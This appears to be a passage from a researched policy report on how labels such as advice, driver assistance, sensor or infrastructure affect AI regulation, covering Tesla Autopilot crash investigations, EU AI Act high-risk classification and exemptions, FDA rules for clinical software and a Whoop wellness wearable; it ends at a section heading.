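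The West Point results weaken the general claim that human oversight fails. Some people resist bad advice fairly well, so it would be wrong to assume that every reviewer simply approves what the system recommends. The results don't contradict Green's proposal, which calls for exactly this kind of evidence.

Workload is a harder problem for Green's proposal. Federal agencies have thousands of AI uses, and most would attract little interest at a public hearing. Approval could become a formality, with a committee accepting a vendor's figures as readily as a clerk accepts a score. An agency might also keep a poor manual process because replacing it would take too much paperwork.

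Besides catching errors, people can hear an appeal, consider evidence that arrived late and answer for the result. These are good reasons to keep a person in the process, but they don't justify skipping the test, because a person can do all of these things with tested software.

### Why driver assistance counts as advice

The experiments above measured errors of commission, so they couldn't show how often people fail to act because a machine gives no warning. Self-steering cars that a driver must supervise provide evidence of such failures, because the driver may watch for hours while nothing goes wrong.

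SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 2 system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over if necessary. From Level 3 upward, the system does all the driving while it is engaged, though at Level 3 a person must take over on request. American regulators call systems at these levels automated driving systems.

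The SAE standard assigns a level according to the manufacturer's design intent, not measured performance. A feature designed for constant supervision is Level 2, even if it can cross a city without the driver touching anything. The same feature would have a higher level if the manufacturer designed it to drive without supervision, even if it drove badly.

There is a sensible reason for this. Performance on a test route cannot settle whether the driver may stop watching, because a car that drives a hundred miles without a fault may still fail on the next one. A manufacturer that tells drivers to keep watching is also being more cautious than one that doesn't. But the standard gives the manufacturer a good deal of control over how its own car is categorized.

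California requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles to test or deploy autonomous vehicles on public roads, and it counts only Level 3 and above as autonomous. Tesla describes Autopilot as Level 2, so it can sell the feature to ordinary drivers without a permit, while a competitor needs one to test a Level 4 car even with a trained safety driver at the wheel.

### What happened to the supervising drivers

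The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, does not approve cars before sale but can investigate defects afterwards. It examined whether Tesla's Autopilot kept drivers attentive enough to supervise it. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) summarizes its review of 956 reported crashes. Investigators set aside 489, for example because another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering and the car left the road. In the other 145, the car left a slippery road.

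The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could determine this, and for at least ten seconds in 19, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In July 2023, for instance, a Tesla at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path, though an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

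The cars monitored these drivers and issued warnings, and the drivers had done enough to pass Tesla's own attention checks. They were supervising in the sense the design required, but many were not ready to act.

NHTSA partly blamed Autopilot's design. It compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that was easy to use and did a lot of the driving. If a driver adjusted the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off. The competing systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed, which made it easier for the driver to stay involved. NHTSA also criticized the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control.

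These figures do not show that Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because a sample of crashes leaves out the times when the driver stepped in and avoided a crash, and the crashes that the system prevented. NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate because Tesla mostly receives data about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to the police set off airbags. The evidence does show that people who are required to supervise a system can fail to do so in a predictable way, and that the product's design affects how often this happens.

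Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it attributed at least 13 fatal crashes partly to foreseeable misuse by drivers and opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem.

### A crash-reporting rule for both categories

NHTSA learned of many of these crashes through an order that has covered both Level 2 systems and automated driving systems since 2021. The companies named in the order must report certain crashes on public roads if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Their reporting duties depend partly on the system's category, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

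| Result of the crash | Level 2 system | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| None of these, but a vehicle is towed away | No report | Report within five days |
| Only less serious property damage | No report | Monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle is involved, or the automated car hits something |

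NHTSA says it requires the extra reports because an automated system does all of the driving. This is a modest use of the category, since manufacturers of systems with a lower level of automation don't have to report minor collisions but must still report serious ones.

In 2026 one commenter asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order. NHTSA refused, saying that reports on Level 2 crashes had informed "numerous" investigations. It expects about 3,700 initial reports a year on Level 2 crashes and 5,400 on crashes involving automated driving systems. A buyer cannot use those totals to judge which category is safer, because companies must report many minor crashes involving automated driving systems and NHTSA does not collect miles driven under the order.

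The order also applies only after a crash. Unlike a permit, which can keep an unsafe car off the road, a report can at best help prevent the next accident. In May 2026 NHTSA asked for a three-year renewal of its authority to collect the reports, and it plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

### Selling assistance as self-driving

Tesla told regulators that its system needed constant supervision but advertised it differently. From May 2021, Tesla used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" on its website and described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California DMV brought a case against the company in November 2023.

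An administrative judge found Tesla's marketing misleading, writing that its naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, 2026). The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025 the California DMV accepted the findings but reduced the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the DMV would suspend its sales license (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

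The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept both licenses. Tesla had already renamed its other driver-assistance feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

The case changed the advertising to match the cars' category but did not change the category. This is consistent, since the DMV found that the cars could not drive themselves. In California, a company that exaggerates what its driver assistance can do risks a penalty for false advertising, but the exaggeration alone does not mean it needs a permit. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, such advertising could move a system into a stricter category.

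In October 2026, Tesla began calling its "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, after German objections that the old name was misleading, but kept the old name in the United States (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). The same month, a US appeals court threw out an order that had let Tesla customers in California sue as a class over the company's self-driving claims (Claims Journal, 2026, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*). The judges found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website (Law360, *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*).

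## Which AI systems does the EU AI Act treat as high-risk?

A system that is high-risk under the EU's AI Act stays high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The category depends on the use the provider intends, and the European Commission reasons in its draft guidelines that human involvement "cannot change the purpose" of the software. Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The scoring software in the earlier hiring example is therefore high-risk in the EU, although the recruiter's involvement keeps it outside California's privacy rules.

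The provider classifies the system before selling it, and first checks whether it meets the Act's definition of an AI system. The definition covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A system can meet it even if it doesn't learn after its release. Because recommendations count as outputs, the definition covers both software that advises people and software that acts on its own. Under Article 2, providers outside Europe have the same duties if they sell in the EU, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

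An AI system can then be high-risk because it belongs to a regulated product or because its use is on a list.

### Regulated products

Annex I of the AI Act lists existing EU safety laws for products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product before it is sold. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

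The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to tighten the definition of a safety component. Lawmakers thought the old wording was unclear and could make the category broader than the risks justified. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or better performance doesn't qualify, unless its failure would be dangerous.

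Software that schedules a lift to save electricity would normally stay outside the category. But if a fault in the software could make the lift move with its doors open, it would be a safety component however the manufacturer described it, because this part of the test depends on what happens when the system fails.

The amending law also stopped most of the AI Act from applying directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

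### Listed uses

Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as welfare and credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can change it under conditions set in the Act.

Being used in one of these areas doesn't make a system high-risk unless its particular use is on the list. A chatbot that explains company policy to new employees isn't used to recruit them, so the recruitment entry doesn't cover it. The list includes software that rates people's creditworthiness, but not software that rates only companies.

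Similar job-matching software may or may not be high-risk, depending on who uses it. The draft guidelines classify a system as high-risk if an employment agency uses it to suggest vacancies to jobseekers, because it affects which jobs they see. If jobseekers use their own tool to rank vacancies, and nobody else sees the ranking, the tool is not high-risk. A bad ranking could make somebody miss the same job in both cases. The Commission distinguishes them because the jobseeker controls the tool and uses it outside the employer's selection process. That seems fair, since a jobseeker can stop using a poor tool but may never learn which jobs an agency's software left out.

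### What the provider says the system is for

The Act distinguishes the purpose a provider states in its materials from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside that purpose. A system can therefore be high-risk before anyone has used it, and a customer's misuse doesn't by itself change what the original provider intended.

General-purpose systems are hard to classify under this scheme because customers can use a chatbot for almost anything. In draft guidelines published on 19 May 2026, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough, so the provider has to state the limits clearly and concretely in all its materials.

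According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the draft in effect creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and "may set a high bar" for rebutting it. Many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which overlap with uses listed in Annex III.

The draft may go further than the Act allows. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on what the provider has specified, but under the draft, it would also depend partly on what the provider failed to exclude. If only specified uses counted, however, a company could avoid the high-risk category by advertising a system for "any office task", even though customers could use it to screen job applicants. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question definitively.

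A clear exclusion also affects the customer. If an employer turns a low-risk chatbot into a tool for ranking CVs, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to supply documentation, explain known faults and give technical access. Under Article 25, as amended in 2026, it doesn't have to do any of this if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The employer would then have to document and test another company's model without that company's help. Many employers couldn't do this, so they have a good reason to respect the exclusion.

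The draft guidelines extend the rule on linked components to AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of connected actions. If one agent collects applications, another extracts each applicant's work history and a third decides whom to recommend, the European Commission would judge them together. The provider could not exempt the collecting agent by arguing that its own work is clerical, because the agents' joint output influences who gets the job.

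### Four grounds for exemption

Under Article 6(3), as given in the European Commission's online text, a provider can exempt a system on the Annex III list from the high-risk category if the system meets at least one of four conditions. Such systems typically have no material influence on the decision they are used for. The table gives examples based on the draft guidelines.

| Condition | Can qualify | Does not qualify |
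|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Turning scanned visa documents into text and filing them in fixed folders | Labelling the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving work a person has finished | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones to find inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
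| A preparatory task | Giving an official the legal provisions relevant to a claim | Recommending how to decide that claim |

Software that compares past decisions can have more influence than the rest of the table suggests, because an official may change a decision after the software flags it as unusual. The official must first reconsider the evidence behind the original decision, and the software should give information about the discrepancy as well as a warning.

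A provider that meets one of the conditions does not have to show separately that the system is safe. The Commission accepts in its draft guidelines that some risks might remain. A document converter that often misreads foreign diplomas could still be performing a narrow procedural task, and the exemption would remove the accuracy requirements that might have revealed the fault. The Commission tries to limit this problem by reading the conditions narrowly and asking in each case whether the output materially influences the decision. Persistent errors about diplomas might well influence it, but the provider would have to check for those errors to know.

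A listed system that profiles people cannot be exempted. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it may involve no judgement or prediction about them. Nor is assessing the risk of a shipment from its route and contents.

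A system that profiles people cannot be exempted from the high-risk category, even if the people it profiles are not the ones a decision is about. The draft guidelines give the example of software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. This software could ordinarily qualify for the exemption as pattern detection, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that is profiling.

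### One CV tool, three descriptions

Suppose a company has a language model that reads CVs. It could sell the model as software that files them, summarises them for a recruiter or ranks the candidates.

The filing product is probably exempt. The European Commission's draft guidelines exempt a system that recognises information in CVs and organises it in a database that recruiters can search. The Commission calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory tasks, an error that the final version may correct. However, the Commission's overview page gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk system. The two examples are compatible if "sorting" means ranking people by merit rather than filing their documents. It would be sensible for a provider that uses the word in its advertising to explain which meaning it intends.

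The boundary is less clear when a recruiter searches the exempt database. The draft guidelines treat a tool as high-risk if recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience, and it searches CV databases and social media and generates a shortlist. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for nurses with five years' experience also chooses the criteria, and might get twelve names, which looks a lot like a shortlist. The difference may be that the database finds exact terms while the sourcing tool assesses how well candidates match, but a modern search function can do either.

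The Commission's recruitment examples do not include summaries of applicants, so a provider would have to apply the general principles. Displaying an unaltered employment history may fall outside the high-risk list, and converting degrees into standard categories can count as a preparatory task. A summary that repeats each applicant's jobs and qualifications in a standard layout therefore has a good claim to exemption. A summary that describes someone as "a strong fit" or compares their experience with the job description does not, because it evaluates the applicant. It would probably also be profiling, which rules out an exemption on any ground.

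Many summaries would fall between these cases. A model that reduces a four-page CV to five lines has to leave most of it out. If the summary keeps a career break and drops a promotion, it may influence the recruiter without explicitly judging the candidate. The provider could call this a preparatory task, and a regulator could reasonably disagree.

The ranking product is high-risk even though recruiters are free to override its ranking. The provider cannot use the exemption because the software evaluates people from their personal data. The draft guidelines give "top 5 candidates" and "high fit" as typical outputs of such a system.

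All three products could use the same model with different written instructions, so a provider could sell a filing product and add ranking in an update. It would have to meet the high-risk requirements before offering the new version.

### What the high-risk category requires

The provider of the ranking product must assess and reduce its risks, check the quality of the data used to train and test it, and make sure the product is accurate and secure enough for its purpose. The provider must also write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and give employers instructions. After the sale, the provider must monitor how the product performs and report serious incidents. Employers' duties include assigning competent people to oversee the software and telling applicants that they use it. Public bodies and some companies must assess the effect of certain high-risk systems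 on fundamental rights before using them.

Neither the provider of the exempt filing product nor its customers have these duties under the high-risk rules. The provider only has to document why the exemption applies and register the product. Other laws still apply, including the GDPR's rules on personal data.

Even when a system is high-risk, its provider can usually sell it without an outside inspection. The provider of a CV-ranking tool, for example, assesses the tool's compliance itself. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by an outside body. For most listed uses, the category therefore determines whether the provider must test the system and keep evidence that a regulator can examine later.

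### How authorities can check an exemption

A provider that claims an exemption must write its assessment before selling the system. Under the draft guidelines, the assessment states the system's intended purpose, why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition exempts it and why it does not profile people. The provider doesn't publish the assessment, but a national authority can demand it at any time.

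The provider must also register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this requirement for exempt systems, and the EU's data-protection authorities objected that this would weaken accountability. The European Parliament and Council kept the requirement, but providers no longer have to summarize their grounds for considering the system not high-risk or list the EU countries where they offer it. They must still state the system's intended purpose and the condition for exemption they rely on.

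A rejected applicant who looks up a CV tool will therefore see that its provider claims a "preparatory task", but not the reasons for the claim. Lawmakers described the change as a way to cut costs and make registration more proportionate. The saving looks small, because the provider must still write out its full reasoning for the authorities. The loss to outsiders is larger, because without the summary, a researcher who suspects that a tool actually ranks people has to find out from its advertising or from someone who has used it.

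National market surveillance authorities can evaluate an exempt system, reclassify it as high-risk, and order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and correct any problems. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those requirements. An EU provider that claims an exemption must at least leave a record, unlike a New York employer that considers itself exempt from the city's hiring law.

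The duties to document and register apply to a provider that accepts its system is on the Annex III list but considers it exempt. A provider that decides its CV tool is a general document organiser, and so not on the list, has no exemption to register. An authority searching the database for misclassified systems would therefore miss the tool, and would need a complaint or a check of products already on the market to find it.

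### Later deadlines

Nobody yet knows how well this arrangement works, because the high-risk rules have not taken effect. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The amending law postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Lawmakers blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards, which turn the Act's general requirements into specific methods. A provider that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

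Guidance on classification is late too. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue guidelines with practical examples, but the draft did not appear until May. The public could comment until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have adopted it.

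Some systems already on the market won't have to comply by the new dates. If a provider lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. An employer could therefore buy a CV-ranking tool in 2029 that has never met the requirements, even though an identical tool that a competitor released after the date must meet them. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

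This exception may not last long for products built on language models, whose makers often replace the underlying model. How long it lasts will depend on which updates regulators count as a significant change in design. A provider might also delay a useful improvement to avoid losing the exception.

### How many systems are high-risk?

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected between 5% and 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. The German organisation appliedAI tested a draft of the law on 106 business AI systems in 2023 and classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk. It could not classify the other 40% with confidence, so the high-risk share of its sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

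Neither estimate is a good guide to the present. The appliedAI sample did not represent all AI in use, and lawmakers have since settled the exemption and changed the definition of a safety component. The study's most useful result is that specialists studying the draft could not classify two systems in five. A small company doing it alone would probably have struggled as well. The Commission's 2026 examples should help, though the CV summaries show that some ordinary products remain hard to classify.

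### The dispute over self-classification

In September 2023, while lawmakers were negotiating the Act, European Digital Rights and more than a hundred other civil-society groups asked them to remove the proposed exemption. The groups argued that it would let developers decide whether the main safety duties applied to them, and that unscrupulous developers would use it to avoid those duties. They wanted every listed use to be high-risk automatically, as the Commission had originally proposed. Lawmakers kept an exemption, but the final Act limits it to the four conditions and bars it for systems that profile people.

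Companies instead complain that the category covers too much harmless software. The draft guidelines offer some support for this, since they place programs that schedule interviews and programs that send applicants a personalised acknowledgement within the recruitment entry, then exempt both. The automatic rule the groups wanted would have required the maker of an acknowledgement program to run a risk-management system and keep technical documentation, even though the program does not select applicants. In 2026 lawmakers accepted part of the industry's case, writing that delays in preparing standards and setting up institutions had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

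Some exemption therefore seems necessary, and the groups' stronger point is about who checks whether a system qualifies for it. A national authority can overrule the provider's assessment, but only after picking that system out of the database. The audit of New York City's enforcement suggested that what an authority finds can depend heavily on how thoroughly it looks.

### Military and national-security systems

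Article 2 of the AI Act excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. According to the Act's preamble, this is because national security is the responsibility of each EU country and international law is the more suitable framework for military AI.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells face-matching software only to an army, for military use, the Act does not apply, even if the same software would be high-risk when used by police. If the company also sells it to the border police, the company must meet the Act's requirements for the police use, while the army's military use remains excluded. If a police force uses the army's version, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use and the police must make sure the system complies.

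The Act does not define national security, so a government could keep a system for watching protesters outside the Act by describing it as a national security tool rather than a policing tool. Authorities and courts could challenge that description, but they would need to know that the system exists, and systems outside the Act are not listed in the EU database.

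## What happens when a system is called a sensor or infrastructure?

Companies often call an AI system a sensor if it measures something, and infrastructure if it helps to run a network such as a power grid. Both words suggest software that works in the background and decides nothing about anyone. In law, either label can lead to more review or less, depending mostly on whether a rule is based on the data a system takes in (its input), what it concludes from that data (its inference), or what could happen if it fails (the consequence).

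### Checking a face and searching for one

The AI Act's high-risk list includes "remote biometric identification". Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or way of walking. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system belongs in this category if it is meant to identify a person, works without that person's active involvement (typically at a distance), and compares their biometric data with a reference database.

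Verification, which only confirms that people are who they claim to be, is not on the list. A camera at an automated border gate may compare a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport's chip. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, the Commission would treat it as remote identification, and so as high-risk. The reasoning is that verification probably has little effect on people's rights, while remote identification can process the faces of a whole crowd without their active involvement.

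The condition about active involvement exempts more systems than one might expect. Under the draft, a stadium can scan everyone at the entrance for people it has banned without the system being high-risk, because fans have to step in front of the camera to get in. But a system is high-risk if it uses cameras on the stadium's walls to help identify a troublemaker in the same crowd later. The draft also counts people as actively involved if they face a scanner to enter a fenced-off city square, where a public authority checks them against a list of terrorism suspects. They at least know about the scan, which protects them from secret surveillance. However, they can refuse only by staying away, and a false match could get them detained just as it could with a hidden camera.

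The category also depends on the input. Under the draft, police software that follows a fleeing suspect from camera to camera counts as biometric identification if it compares their walk with a stored profile, but not if it uses their clothing and body outline. Either method could lead officers to the wrong person. There is still a good reason to treat them differently, because people can change their jacket but not their face, and a biometric system can find them again years later.

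### Emotions and tiredness

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Physical states such as pain and fatigue do not count as emotions. The Act classifies these systems as high-risk and bans them in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission cites serious doubts about the science, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

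One of the draft's examples is a system that watches a video-game player's posture, facial expressions, eye closures and gaze for signs of excitement or frustration, so the developer can improve the game. Another watches the same four things in a driver for signs of drowsiness, and can take over the car and stop it. The draft classes the game system as high-risk but not the driver system, although a mistake by the driver system could kill someone.

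This makes sense only because the biometrics rules deal with intrusion and unreliable science, while other parts of the law cover physical danger. The driver system might still be high-risk as a safety component of the car. The Commission gives lane assistance as an example of such a component, though the AI Act leaves most detailed vehicle requirements to vehicle-safety law.

A provider could try to avoid the category by choosing a different word for an emotion. Under the draft, software that detects an "angry attitude" from biometric data still counts as emotion recognition. "Loss of focus" is harder to classify, because it usually means drowsiness in a car but could mean boredom in an office. The draft treats boredom as an emotion, and software that inferred it from employees' faces would normally be illegal.

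### One station camera

Suppose a metro operator buys software to analyse the pictures from its station cameras. The table applies the draft's biometrics rules to different versions of the software, assuming none qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption.

| What the software infers | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How many people are on the platform | Not high-risk | It detects people without identifying them |
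| Where the person in the red scarf went | Not high-risk | Clothing is not biometric data |
| A passenger's age group | Not high-risk | EU privacy law does not class age as sensitive data |
| Whether a passenger at the gate has a face-scan ticket | Not high-risk | The passenger deliberately approaches the camera |
| A passenger's ethnic origin | High-risk | It infers a sensitive characteristic from the body |
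| Whether people in the crowd are getting angry | High-risk | It infers emotions |
| Who a passer-by is, from a database of faces | High-risk | It identifies people who have not taken part |
| The same, live, for the police | Prohibited, with narrow exceptions | The Act bans most live identification by police in public places |

The operator could move from the first row to the seventh with a software update, without changing the cameras, so an inspector who looked only at the hardware would not notice.

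The row on ethnic origin is the least convincing. The AI Act prohibits systems that infer individuals' race from biometric data, but the draft treats inferring ethnic origin as only high-risk. It is hard to see how software could reliably guess one from a face without guessing the other.

### Software that advises doctors

In American medicine, the input can settle the category before anyone asks what the software concludes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

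1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test on a sample such as blood, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
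4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The FDA issued new guidance on this software on January 6, 2026, according to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026*. Guidance can change how the agency interprets and enforces the conditions, but only Congress can change the conditions themselves.

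Two programs might help a doctor decide whether to remove a mole. The first uses the doctor's typed description and the patient's history, recommends a biopsy and displays the guideline it followed. It could meet all four conditions. The second analyses a photograph of the mole and makes the same recommendation. It fails the first condition and is a device, even if the doctor examines the mole carefully and often disagrees with the software.

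The different treatment is reasonable because a doctor can compare a typed description with a guideline but cannot easily trace how a model got from thousands of pixels to "biopsy". The image condition is also easy to check and hard to avoid with a disclaimer. By contrast, the fourth condition depends on whether the doctor can review the reasoning, and the experiments with cadets and recruiters suggest that people who can check advice don't necessarily check it well. The first program could also do as much harm as the second if it applied the wrong guideline.

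### Whoop and the wellness category

Fitness wristbands also read signals from the body, but they can avoid FDA review in other ways. The Cures Act excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Under a separate policy dating from 2016, the FDA does not examine whether a low-risk product intended only for "general wellness" is a device, and does not enforce the rules for devices on it.

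In 2025 Whoop, a Boston company that sells a fitness wristband, offered a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. It estimated the wearer's blood pressure each day from overnight sensor readings, which the wearer first calibrated with an ordinary cuff, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown*. Whoop told customers that the feature was not a medical device and could not diagnose anything, and it told the FDA that the exclusion for lifestyle software applied.

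The FDA rejected this in its *Warning Letter* (2025), dated July 14. It wrote that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, even if the label doesn't mention either. It also cited the feature's green, yellow and orange gauge and Whoop's promise of "medical-grade" insights. The disclaimers were not enough, because the product was designed to estimate blood pressure and some people were already using it to monitor their hypertension.

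The FDA also considered the harm an error could cause. Someone with hypertension who got falsely low estimates might feel reassured and go without treatment, and high blood pressure often has no symptoms. The possible results include stroke and heart failure. The FDA therefore did not consider the feature low-risk, so it would have fallen outside the wellness policy even if its purpose had been acceptable.

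Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, called the FDA's approach in the letter aggressive and noted that less than a month earlier Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had told Congress he wanted all Americans to use wearables. But the agency repeated its position in September 2025, stating that blood-pressure devices were neither solely for wellness nor low-risk (quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices*).

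The FDA reversed that position in January 2026. Its new guidance allows non-invasive products that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or blood oxygen to count as wellness products. According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the readings must be only for wellness, must not endanger safety and must not replace an FDA-authorised device. In June the agency closed Whoop's case. Krueger wrote in *Closeout Letter* (2026) that the FDA did not intend to enforce the device requirements against the feature "as modified", citing both Whoop's changes and the new guidance. The letter does not list the changes, so an outsider can't tell how much the decision depended on them rather than on the new guidance.

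The danger of false reassurance depends on how accurate the estimates are, and a new category does not make them more accurate. Whoop's estimates may be accurate: the company reported training its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and validating it against clinical readings, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*. But a wearer cannot take the wellness category as evidence of accuracy. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* stresses that being covered by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

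One argument for the new policy is that many people never measure their blood pressure, and a rough estimate might prompt some of them to see a doctor. If every such feature needed FDA clearance, fewer companies would offer one. But the restrictions on wellness products reduce this benefit. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), a product may suggest that the wearer consult a professional only if the message does not mention a specific disease or diagnostic threshold. A wearer whose estimates stay high for weeks may therefore get a vague suggestion when a plain warning about hypertension would be more useful.

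European regulators may be stricter about a wristband that infers something much less medical. Under the European Commission's draft, a smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood from their voice or heart rate is high-risk, even if nobody else sees the result. *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, an article on the German technology site heise online, predicts that this example will cause debate in the wearables industry.

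### Safety components in power, water and traffic

The AI Act's high-risk list also covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Lawmakers worried that failures could endanger many people at once. As with the lift software described earlier, a component can qualify because of its purpose or because its failure would be dangerous.

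For products, the European Commission gives the example of fuel-saving software in a household gas appliance. The software could be a safety component if its failure might produce carbon monoxide. Software that only learns when a family likes the heating on is not a safety component, because its failure would leave the house cold or raise the bill.

For infrastructure, the Commission's draft focuses on the narrower question of whether the AI directly protects the physical integrity of the network. Software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, while software that only analyses traffic flow is not. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water system is high-risk, so calling something a sensor does not always mean less review. A camera system that guards the perimeter of an electricity site is also high-risk, but a metro camera that counts passengers is not.

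Some of the draft's examples are hard to reconcile. It puts a robot that patrols a heating plant outside the category because the robot can detect problems but not act on them. The water-pressure sensor also only detects problems, yet it is inside the category. Missing a drop in water pressure may be more dangerous than missing the problems the robot looks for, but that is not the reason the Commission gives.

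A system's category also depends on who runs it. Under the draft, AI in these networks is high-risk only if a national government has identified the operator as critical under a 2022 EU directive. The same pressure sensor would be outside the category at a water company that is not on the government's list. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the category a "narrow gateway". Vendors may not know which of their customers are on the list, because operators need not disclose their status. The Commission suggests that vendors can build to the high-risk standard anyway, or that operators can demand this in their contracts.

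### Why cybersecurity software is left out

AI used only for cybersecurity does not count as a safety component in critical infrastructure. The draft's examples include software that monitors a power grid's communication network for intruders. The Commission reasons that such software has no direct safety role and works independently of the systems that control the physical grid.

Yet an intruder who gets past the software may be able to reach the systems it protects and cut off the power. The exclusion makes sense if separate equipment would still keep the grid safe, but it applies no matter how much the operator depends on the software.

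The exclusion does not cover products. The Commission would treat cybersecurity software in a regulated product, such as a lift or a machine, as a safety component if its failure could endanger people. An intrusion detector could therefore be high-risk in a factory machine but not in the power grid.

### A forecast that the operator follows

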